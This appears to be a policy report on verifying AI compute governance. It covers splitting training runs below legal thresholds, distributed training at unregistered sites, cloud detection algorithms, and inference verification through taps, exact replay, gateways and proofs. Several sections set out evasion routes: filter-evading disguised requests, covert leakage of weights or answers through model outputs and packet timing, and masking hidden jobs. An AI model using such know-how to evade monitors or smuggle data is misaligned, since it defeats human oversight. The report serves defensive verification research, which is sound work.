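A disguised computation still has to do all the work of the original, plus whatever the disguise requires. Encryption can multiply the work by thousands. In the construction by Ball and colleagues, the model has to solve the time-lock puzzle before it can read the hidden request, so a prompt that looks ordinary takes unusually long to process. If the filter is much faster than the model, the puzzle must be slow enough that the filter cannot solve it, so the delay cannot be made negligible.

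For a large job, this extra work makes hiding harder. Suppose a company declares enough permitted work to fill its data centre, while secretly training a forbidden model there. It must either leave some of the declared work undone, which a check might reveal, or find extra capacity.

Inspectors may miss some spare capacity. If they can account for a data centre's work only to within 5%, a centre with ten thousand H100s could conceal the output of 500. At full speed, those 500 would take about 23 days to reach 10^24 operations, the limit on new training runs in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A company might also know a faster way to do the declared work than inspectors expect, finish early and use the time left over. Accounting therefore limits how much work a cheater can hide, but how well it does so depends on how accurately inspectors estimate what the declared work requires.

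The extra computing needed to hide a forbidden task offers much less protection when the task is small. A hidden request for a few paragraphs might take a hundred times as much computing as an open one, but the total would still be very small.

### When every piece is authorised

The impossibility results and the sampling formula do not contradict each other. The former rule out a method that catches every violation, while the latter gives the chance of catching one violation among many. But sampling depends on the inspector being able to recognise a violation in the sample. If every piece is authorised, p is zero, and the chance of finding a violation is

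1 − (1 − 0)^n = 0,

however many pieces the inspector checks. Someone who examined every request in the salary example would confirm that each covered at least three people. Ewa's salary would be public anyway.

More checks, better filters and heavier penalties cannot stop splitting, because each piece is permitted on its own. The rule has to apply to something larger, such as a customer's total use. An inspector could then choose customers at random and examine everything each of them did. If one customer in a thousand is splitting forbidden work, the inspector would need about 3,000 complete reviews for a 95% chance of finding one. That is far more work than checking 3,000 requests, and it intrudes much more on honest customers.

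These reviews fail if the evader spreads the pieces over accounts that the provider cannot connect. Each account's history is then innocent too, so p is zero again. As the proof about unconnected accounts showed, deeper analysis of the same records may not help.

### Conditions that favour each side

Hiding has the advantage when the inspector can observe only separate requests, the forbidden task is small and honest people want the same pieces. Detection has the advantage when the inspector can observe hardware or whole projects, the task needs a great deal of computing, and the cheater has much to lose. In practice the conditions often pull in different directions:

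| Situation | Which side it favours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large forbidden job disguised as permitted work, on chips open to inspection | Detection | The work uses capacity, and checks can find false records |
| Many jobs under one verified customer, with a limit on the total | Detection | The provider can add up the operations |
| A large encrypted job, where the whitelist excludes encryption | Detection | The inspector needs to recognise only that the job is encrypted |
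| A short harmful exchange in code | Hiding | Disguise costs little, and a random check would probably miss it |
| Several common questions, asked through unconnected accounts | Hiding | No piece or account contains a violation |
| A task that the user wants to complete once, whatever the consequences | Neither side reliably | Detection may come too late, and a penalty does not deter |

The last case needs prevention, because finding a violation afterwards does not undo it. So the checks have to come before the answer and catch nearly every attempt, not a sample.

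Large projects made of small authorised jobs are the hardest cases in which to judge whether hiding is easier than detection. Their size makes their total chip use hard to conceal, but checking the jobs individually would find nothing. Detection depends on whether anyone has records from enough providers to add the jobs together, and on how much the project loses by running in small pieces.

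## Can a restricted training run be divided into jobs below the threshold?

A developer can divide a training run into jobs that each stay below a size limit, and running the jobs one after another adds almost no overhead. Splitting the run doesn't make it legal in the EU or California, where the limit applies to all the training that goes into a model. The chance of detection depends mainly on who owns the chips. If a few large cloud companies pooled their records, they could probably detect a split run on rented chips. A developer with its own chips at many small sites would be much harder to catch.

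### The offence of structuring cash

US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000. The bank must verify the identity of the person at the counter, record anyone that person is acting for, and keep a copy of the report for five years, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use. It must also add up the cash transactions that it knows one person made, or had others make, at any of its branches on the same business day. A bank must therefore report three $4,000 deposits that it knows one person made at three branches on the same day.

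Deposits of $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday do not trigger a report, because the bank has no duty to add up deposits made on different days. They may still be a crime. In 1986 Congress made it an offence to break up transactions to evade a report, after several appeal courts had held that the existing law did not cover this. The offence applies to any amount, at any number of banks, over any number of days. According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, the transactions need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any single day. The source of the money makes no difference, so a shopkeeper can commit the offence with legally earned money.

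Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant structured transactions to evade a reporting requirement. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that they also had to prove the defendant knew structuring was illegal, and many pending cases failed. Congress removed that requirement later that year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*.

A pattern of deposits just under the limit is weak evidence of purpose. The bank regulators and FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, confirmed that such a pattern alone does not oblige a bank to file a suspicious activity report. The bank must file one if it has reason to suspect evasion. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the tax service's watchdog, found that the owners had obtained the money legally in 91% of the 278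 structuring investigations where its source could be determined. Tax investigators had generally seized money based on the pattern before asking the owners about it. The U.S. Code now lets the tax service seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was concealing another crime.

### How AI laws add up compute

Any later training by the original developer, or by somebody acting for it, counts towards the same model's total under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, even after the model is released, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidelines. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that a developer may have to notify the Commission during training if it can foresee that the model will pass the threshold. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*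 (2025) are not binding, but they state that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold.

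The EU's count is weakest when a model changes hands. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and a second company independently adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold, but neither company would seem to be responsible for a model above it. The first company stayed below the threshold, and the second used 31% of the original compute, less than the third that would make it a provider in its own right. If the second company were secretly working for the first, its compute would count towards the first company's model, but a regulator would need evidence of the connection.

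When several businesses have one owner, banks presume that the businesses are independent, but drop that presumption if, for example, they share staff and an address or keep paying each other's expenses. A regulator could apply similar tests to AI companies. California considered a simpler approach in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that was vetoed. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have applied to any use of at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, whoever did it.

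AI developers count their own compute, so a developer that splits its training run only lowers its chance of being found out. With cash deposits, by contrast, the bank files the report. It has no stake in keeping the customer's deposit secret and faces penalties for failing to report it.

### Jobs in sequence, jobs in parallel, and masking

Cloud companies could watch for training runs split up to stay below a compute threshold, much as banks watch for deposits split up to avoid reporting rules. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes how they might detect this practice, called compute structuring, which takes three forms.

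The simplest way to divide a training run is into a sequence of jobs. The first job trains the model for a while and saves the partly trained weights, and the next job continues from there, perhaps at another company. This is also the cheapest way, because the technical work hardly changes.

A developer can instead run several jobs in parallel. Each job trains its own copy of the model on a share of the training data, and the jobs regularly exchange updates to the weights. The developer has to move far more data between accounts than when running the jobs in sequence, where only the saved weights pass from one job to the next.

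The third form, masking, disguises a training job as another kind of work. A developer might add fake internet traffic so that the job resembles a chatbot service, or imitate the memory use of a climate simulation.

Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- These companies can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
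- They verify who their customers are.
- They share records of large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months.

Under the last assumption, Seferis and Fist aim to delay secret training rather than make it impossible. They would count a delay of three years or more as success, because the rest of the field would have moved on by then. The fourth assumption is the furthest from current practice. They regard the obstacle as political, since the US, the EU and China would have to agree on what to share.

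### Two algorithms for detecting a split run

The first algorithm sorts individual jobs. A job counts as training if the customer declares it as such. Otherwise the cloud company compares three measurements with set limits: the total number of operations, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, a job that reaches one or two counts as "potentially training", and the rest count as "non-training". For a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10^24, so that the algorithm still flags a piece a hundredth the size of the reporting threshold.

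The second algorithm adds up all of one customer's jobs that might be training, over every possible period. It adds jobs that follow one another, then jobs that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data, then combinations of the two. If a total reaches 10^26 operations, or the combined speed is too high, the customer is due for an inspection.

Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations into six consecutive jobs of 2 × 10^25, alternating between two cloud companies. Each job is only a fifth of the reporting threshold but 20 times the limit for potential training. From the pooled records, the total after each job is:

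| Job | Cloud company | Operations so far | Result of the size test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 × 10^25 | Pass |
| 2 | B | 4 × 10^25 | Pass |
| 3 | A | 6 × 10^25 | Pass |
| 4 | B | 8 × 10^25 | Pass |
| 5 | A | 10^26 | Inspect |

Without pooled records, company A would have counted 6 × 10^25 at this point and company B 4 × 10^25, and neither would have raised an alarm.

The speed test would probably work sooner. Seferis and Fist want the speed limit to be low enough that a frontier run below it takes at least three or four years. Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives about 10^18 operations per second, the full speed of roughly 1,070 H100s. If each job in the example took 20 days, even the first would run at eleven times that speed.

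A limit this low would also catch many honest customers. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because only a few companies can pay for frontier training, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for more than 14,000 clusters of 1,070. The size test could catch honest customers too, since a company that trains ten unrelated models with 10^25 operations each uses 10^26 in total. An inspector would then have to find out whether any weights passed from one job to the next.

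Seferis and Fist argue that masking a job only adds work, so a job above the limits stays above them. This holds as long as the developer keeps the same training method. A method that needs less bandwidth would lower one of the three measurements without any masking.

### The failure that Seferis and Fist concede

Parallel jobs are detectable because the copies of the model have to communicate. By 2024, researchers had cut this communication about 500-fold, but only for models with up to a billion weights. Seferis and Fist argue that even after a 1,000-fold cut, a frontier run would still produce a great deal of traffic, in regular bursts.

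They concede that their method would fail if the jobs needed almost no communication. For example, a developer could train a model's many specialised parts, called experts, separately and join them at the end. Researchers had reported doing this with small models, but nobody had shown that it works for frontier models. Detection would be harder still if a developer could use a hundred jobs, each a hundredth of the full run, rather than ten larger ones.

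The order of the two algorithms creates another gap, because the second adds up only jobs that the first has marked as possible training. If a developer runs many small, slow, modestly connected jobs in parallel, the first algorithm marks them as "non-training" and the second never counts them. Seferis and Fist say that the limits should be low enough to make frontier training infeasible below them, but research on training across small sites casts doubt on whether such limits exist.

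### Training at sites too small to register

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers a hypothetical developer that buys its own chips instead of renting them from a cloud company. The developer keeps each site to at most 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered, and connects the sites by ordinary internet at 100 megabits per second. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit behind the draft treaty. He considers only pre-training, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to spread over many sites.

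The method is called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training. Each site, or group of sites, has a copy of the model and trains it for a set number of steps, H. The sites then average their changes, and all continue from the result. In ordinary parallel training, the copies exchange updates after every step.

The sites also compress what they send about 150-fold. For a model with 160 billion weights, a full set of changes to the weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 320 gigabytes. Compression reduces this to about 2.1 gigabytes, which takes just under three minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. If the run were instead split into separate matrix multiplications, sending the intermediate results would take thousands of years.

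Rahman measures the cost in lost efficiency:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_throughput is the number of training operations that the chips actually perform. C_local is the number that a single cluster would need for the same progress. The efficiency η is the product of up to four factors:

- η_H, for copies drifting apart between exchanges. It costs about 2 to 10%.
- η_comp, for errors introduced by compression. It costs about 1%.
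- η_rep, for averaging copies that have learned from different data. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15, so it usually matters most.
- η_act, for compressing intermediate results when several sites share one copy of the model. It applies only in that case.

The last factor, χ, accounts for the size of the model. Because each site has little memory, the developer has to train a smaller model than would be ideal and feed it far more data, which is a less productive use of compute. These are Rahman's cheapest networks for reaching several levels of compute:

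| Target (C_local) | Sites | Efficiency η | C_quality | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25, as for Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The targets of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 match the thresholds in the draft treaty, the EU's AI Act and SB 53, respectively. In the last row, each pair of sites shares one copy of the model. This allows a larger model and is why η is higher than in the row above.

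For $3.8 billion, the developer gets a model about as good as one a well-equipped company could train with 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A law that counts operations would treat the network more severely than the table suggests, since it would count C_throughput. At an efficiency of 0.37, the 34 sites perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations to make 10^25 operations' worth of progress, so they would exceed the EU's threshold long before they finished.

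### How long the developer can wait

These prices assume that the developer is willing to train for 740 days. Rahman takes the limit from a formula for how long a run can usefully last:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three growth rates are for hardware, software and investment. When they are high, a developer who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake one who started early. Rahman assumes the slow growth that might follow a strict treaty: 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for investment. At the rates he gives for today's unregulated conditions, the limit is about four and a half months.

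The EU and California apply their thresholds under today's conditions. In four and a half months, the 34 sites would do less than a fifth of the work. To reach the same target, the developer would need more than five times as many sites, which would cost over $160 million, and probably more because efficiency falls as sites are added. Rahman writes that even six-month runs would pass the thresholds by wide margins, but the cheapest networks in his table only just reach their targets in two years. His figures therefore estimate the cost of evading a treaty better than the cost of evading current law.

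The estimates also extrapolate a long way. The largest real run of this kind, Covenant-72B, trained a model with 72.7 billion weights using 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about a twentieth of 10^25. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies, while his networks have up to 250 times as many copies. He thinks the finding that such networks can pass the thresholds is robust, but he expects substantial errors in the exact figures above 10^26. Covenant-72B offers some support, since it spent 94.5% of its time computing rather than waiting for data and its quality matched that of Meta's Llama 2 70B with far fewer training tokens.

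### A memory threshold for clusters

The draft treaty already prohibited this kind of training, because its definition of a cluster included chips "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they were. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the prohibition was hard to enforce because, if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

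The definition also measured only computing power, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's A100s are slightly less powerful than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. A site with the A100s can hold a much larger model without registering. Rahman therefore proposes also requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and MIRI has changed its draft accordingly.

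This would reduce the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. A developer would need about five times as many sites to get a model of the same quality. Rahman estimates that the cost of a 10^25-operation model would rise by about 50%, while MIRI wrote in an earlier summary that costs would nearly double. A developer who could already afford $31 million could afford either increase. The main benefit of the change is that inspectors and informants would have more sites to find.

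Rahman rates the other countermeasures separately against private developers and states:

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
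| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |

Slowing internet connections to 10 megabits per second would raise the cost of the 10^25 network from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but a government would have to slow nearly everybody's connection. Monitoring traffic would do little to reveal the network, because each site needs less than 40 megabits per second, below the average US household's upload speed of 57, and the developer can encrypt the data and vary when it is sent.

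A chip registry addresses the problem more directly, since inefficient training needs more chips. Some proposed chips could also prove their location by answering signals from servers at known locations, because the delay in their replies limits how far away they can be. However, most existing chips lack the necessary firmware, and a developer could mix them with newer ones.

Whistleblowing is most promising for large networks, because somebody has to install and repair the machines at every site. Rahman suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty. According to MIRI's summary, an evader would probably need tens of thousands of sites. Rahman's table lists 4,706 sites for a training run of 10^26 operations, but only 34 for 10^25 and two for 10^24, and a few trusted employees could maintain two sites. Inspectors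 would also have to visit several sites at once, because the newest versions of DiLoCo continue training when some sites drop out.

### How far training over the internet could grow

Most people who train models over the internet do so openly, including several start-ups that use spare chips contributed by volunteers or partners. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in December 2025 that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional runs. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for frontier runs.

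To estimate how long this growth could last, Epoch AI looked at other networks of scattered computers. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. The machines behind Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and AI hardware of the same value could train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could become 50 to 5,000 times larger but are unlikely to catch up with frontier runs this decade.

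These projects can matter for the law without catching up with the frontier, because the legal thresholds stay fixed as the frontier advances. Epoch AI put their largest existing runs at about 6 × 10^23 operations. A 50-fold increase would produce a run of 3 × 10^25, three times the EU's threshold. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 is less than twice the size of their largest existing runs.

An evader could not grow a network in quite the same way, because it could not advertise for volunteers and stay secret. It would have to buy or smuggle its chips, which is why Rahman emphasizes financial investigations.

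### Do the papers disagree?

Seferis and Fist are optimistic about detection and Rahman is pessimistic, but they are mostly describing different developers. Seferis and Fist describe a developer that rents chips from companies that know its name and share their records, while Rahman describes one that owns its chips and has no supplier watching what it does with them.

If Rahman's network were moved into the cloud, each of its 34 sites would have 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, which at full speed would together perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 740 days. The developer could divide this into three consecutive jobs per site, each below 10^24 operations and far below the speed limit. Unless the connections between servers were unusually fast, the first algorithm would mark every job as "non-training" and the second would have nothing to add up. But a cloud company that counted the customer's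 chips would see 544 of them in constant use for two years. If the developer spread the sites over 34 shell companies, detection would depend on whether anybody could link the companies.

The one real disagreement about facts is over communication between parallel jobs. Seferis and Fist expected this traffic to reveal the jobs even after a 1,000-fold reduction. Rahman's network cuts it about 2,850-fold by exchanging updates only every 19 steps and compressing them 150-fold. The evidence now favours Rahman, because Seferis and Fist relied on experiments with models of up to a billion weights, and Covenant-72B is more than 70 times larger. Cloud companies would therefore do better to rely on customers' identities and total chip use than on traffic between jobs.

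For chips outside the cloud, a registry of owners would be the closest equivalent to a bank's records. How complete it has to be depends on the threshold. The 10^26 network needs about 75,000 chips, or roughly one for every 200 H100-equivalents in existence at the end of 2025, and a reasonably good registry should be enough to detect that many going missing. But the 10^25 network needs only 544, and a registry that omitted just one H100-equivalent in every 10,000 would leave about 1,570 unaccounted for.

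## Can inspectors confirm that only listed work was run?

Inspectors could probably confirm that a data centre's recorded inference matched what the operator declared, without reading anyone's prompts or learning a model's weights. Researchers have shown on real chips that a checker can repeat a declared run exactly. Equipment that records traffic in a way two rival governments would both accept is still only a design, and nobody has tested a complete system.

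A registry of chips records where the chips are but not what they are running. A verifier could ask to read everything, but few operators would agree, because the traffic contains customers' conversations and the machines hold weights that a rival would like to steal. The verifier wants evidence that the prover, which owns the chips, did not make up its records, while the prover wants no secrets to leave the building.

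### One request, from the cable to the verdict

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system for the hardest case, in which the prover and verifier are rival states and neither trusts chips the other has made. Cankaya published this MIRI working paper partly so that experts would point out its mistakes.

The system relies on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the data gives a completely different fingerprint. No one knows a practical way to find other data with the same fingerprint, or to recover the data from the fingerprint. So if the verifier receives the fingerprint of a record today, the prover cannot substitute a different record next year. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

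Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The request travels down a cable to a group of perhaps a few hundred chips, and the reply comes back the same way. A network tap on the cable copies the passing data and computes a hash for each group of packets. The tap's circuits are deliberately made too simple to reprogram, and they cannot detect where the customer's request begins or ends.

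The hashes go to the verifier over an optical fibre. A splitter sends the same signal to the prover, who recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else is leaving. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest of what each stretch of hashes contains.

Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including those that cover the contract. The check then has five steps:

1. The prover copies the matching data, the manifest entry and the technical details of the run into a sealed group of computers inside its own building.
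2. Those computers hash the data and compare the results with the hashes that the verifier has held since the day of the request.
3. They run the declared model on the request again and compare its reply with the recorded one.
4. They check the run against the rules, for instance whether the model is on the whitelist.
5. They compare verdicts and, if they agree, release a minimal result, such as the hashes that passed.

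At least three separate computers do this work. The prover trusts one of them, the verifier another, and a third party the last.

If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the prover has failed. If the replay gives a different reply, either the declaration was false or something went wrong, and an investigation has to find out which. If the computers disagree, they release nothing and an investigation follows. This last rule leaves a small leak, because the verifier could make its computer disagree to send out one bit of information. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how many disagreements to tolerate.

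Cankaya avoids any chip that both sides must trust, because arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics for nuclear inspections and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A fibre splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. For replays that need a lot of computation, a party can use fast chips it doesn't trust, as long as it withholds the prover's claimed answer from them, so that they have to do the computation to produce a match.

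The design still needs guards, cameras and inspections to ensure that no data bypass the taps. It also does not cover data centres the verifier does not know about.

### Getting the same answer twice

Replay is only useful if an honest rerun gives the same output, and often it does not. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add up thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, so a dishonest prover could blame a mismatch on rounding.

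Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that these differences are rarely random. On the same type of chip with the same software and settings, repeated runs usually matched in every bit. The exceptions came from certain routines for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order they happen to arrive. For software that avoids such routines, the prover has to record:

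- the type of chip;
- the exact weights;
- how the chips divided the work;
- the software versions;
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips processed together at each step.

Only the batch size changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one number per step.

Cankaya then wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and predicts every rounding decision of an Nvidia chip. Cankaya tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights that alternates between two kinds of block. The emulator exactly matched four types of chip on the simpler kind, and it matched all 71 million intermediate values compared on the more complicated kind. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) also reproduces Nvidia chips' matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, including those used in training.

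Rounding can then help the verifier. If an operator declares eight requests but secretly runs a ninth in the same batch, the order of additions may change and alter the last digits of the other results. But Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and that batch size stopped mattering when the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software, including DeepSeek-V4's, removes the effect. A treaty might therefore have to require software that preserves it, even though engineers would normally consider removing it an improvement.

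The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token and now account for most frontier models. Cankaya expects that adding them will require no new kind of arithmetic. Training is harder to emulate because some of its standard routines add numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can choose predictable alternatives.

The verifier needs only a modest amount of compute because it replays only a sample. Cankaya considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active weights. Replaying them takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, which one H100 at full speed could do in a little over an hour. The emulator would need many more processors because nobody has optimised it for speed.

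A matching replay does not prove that the original run used as much chip time as the prover claimed. Baker and colleagues describe a prover that submits code containing useless calculations but never carries them out. The output is still correct, and the prover can use the time saved for a hidden job. They consider this the hardest such trick to address. A separate physical measurement might help. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, for example, Kimpson (2026) used electrical current to check declared work.

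### How much a reply could hide

A hidden job is of little use to the prover unless its result gets out. If every cable is monitored, the prover might still hide the result in ordinary replies by choosing among words that would all look natural. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a scheme that limits how much the prover could hide this way. All traffic passes through a checkpoint that records commitments. The verifier sometimes picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well.

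If the permitted computation assigns probability p to a token, then −log₂ p bits of that token remain unexplained. Models normally choose each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can work out which token the model should have chosen.

| What the verifier checks | Tokens that would pass | Unexplained bits per token | Room in a 1,000-token reply |
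|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any of the 16 | 4 | 4,000 bits |
| Whether the model could have written the reply | Four, all equally likely | 2 | 2,000 bits |
| Replay with the seed, allowing for rounding | One, except that two are nearly tied at one position in 20 | 0.05 | 50 bits |
| Exact replay with the seed | One | 0 | 0 bits |

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested the third kind of check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), using models with 3 to 30 billion weights. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so an unchecked token could carry about 17 bits. Replay reduced this to less than 0.5% of that maximum, or about 0.1 bits. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related test of whether a provider used the declared model and settings. The test allows for harmless numerical noise.

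Rinberg and colleagues wanted to stop thieves from smuggling out a model's weights. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. A larger cluster produces far more text to hide things in. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second:

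200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in 2.3 days. Without replay, at 17 bits per token, it would take about 20 minutes. Both figures are worst cases that assume every chip is busy with customers and the prover controls every reply. Even so, allowing for rounding differences would let too much data leak from the largest clusters, which is a strong reason to prefer exact replay.

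Smaller secrets would take much less time to leak. At 40 million bits per second, a 2,000-character text (16,000 bits) would leak in less than a thousandth of a second.

### Other ways out of the building

Information can also be hidden in the packets that carry the replies. Every packet has a header, and some header fields can take almost any value. The order and timing of packets could also encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It would overwrite those header fields, release packets in a fixed order on a fixed schedule, and hash their contents for later checks.

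Some header fields must be unpredictable for security, but a party that chose their values alone could hide a message in them. The prover and verifier therefore choose the values jointly. Each commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. Neither can control the result, because each commits before learning the other's number.

The prover could still fake hardware failures to leak information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips have about 96 real failures a day. When a failure cuts off a reply of up to 8,000 tokens, the point where it stops can convey about 13 bits. That gives roughly 1,250 bits a day, so the 2,000-character text would take about two weeks. They think trying to block every bit is probably futile. If exact replay had closed the channel in the replies, the gateway would make smuggling out a trained model very slow,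 but a patient prover could still extract a short answer.

The gateway also doesn't limit what comes in. Customers can write anything in a prompt, so instructions for a hidden job could look like ordinary requests. Data could also leave through radio signals and power cables, which the data centre would have to block separately.

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a few engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. So far they have simulated it in software at about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion a second.

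### Leaving no room for a hidden job

A verifier can also try to prevent the hidden job from running. Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and the listed model fills 60. The remaining 20 could hold a second model with 10 billion weights. In a memory challenge, the verifier fills the spare memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and later asks for the contents of randomly chosen addresses. A prover that had overwritten the data would have to fetch it from elsewhere and would reply late.

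According to Cankaya, reading a server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, fetching data from another server's memory takes 1,000 to 2,000, and reading from even the fastest solid-state drives takes about 3,000. Filling the working memory of a whole group of servers would interrupt their service for tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has run early experiments, but as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

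One theorist has tried to do without taps, guards and sealed rooms by using only software. The verifier fills the machine's memory with data, then sends questions so quickly that a machine that had discarded much of the data could not keep up. Keeping up would show that the machine was doing almost nothing else.

Showing that it is running one allowed program and little else is much harder. The theorist's approach is obfuscation, which converts a program into a form that a computer can run but nobody can understand. Obfuscation this strong would slow the program enormously. The scheme's security is also only a conjecture, and its author thinks the work is fairly likely to contain major errors.

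The author also doubts that the problem is well motivated. If the United States and China wanted chips that could run only one approved model, they could put them all in a data centre in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together. The author would first look for something that governments need to verify and can't verify by simpler methods. This objection seems right for a treaty between two states that can station people in each other's buildings. Software-only checks would be more attractive if inspectors could not visit, but they would then also have trouble knowing which hardware was producing the answers.

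### Proofs in place of replay

Some chips can provide evidence of what they run. A protected area, called a trusted execution environment, records which software started and signs the record with a key built into the chip. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use these environments to keep users' AI requests private, so companies have a commercial reason to improve them. She thinks the biggest problem is that the hardware is hard to audit. A rival state probably would not trust the chip's manufacturer, even though a customer might.

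Zero-knowledge proofs let a verifier check that a given model gave a given reply without seeing the weights or trusting a chip. The prover performs extra calculations to produce a short proof, and a false claim has practically no chance of passing. No sealed room is needed, because the verifier's computers never handle the secret data.

These proofs are slow to produce. In a test that Cankaya cites, one A100 took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At full speed, the same chip could do the underlying computation in about 0.2 seconds. Such proofs typically take at least a thousand times as much work as the computation, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026).

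Proving only a sample of requests reduces the compute needed. One chip takes 803 seconds to produce a proof, so it can produce about 108 a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips producing proofs for a fleet of 200,000 chips could show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of a day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips for the same assurance, if the compute needed per proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in tests on small models.

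The proofs also use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, so their outputs can differ slightly. An exact match would require a proof that reproduces the chip's rounding, which is still an unsolved problem.

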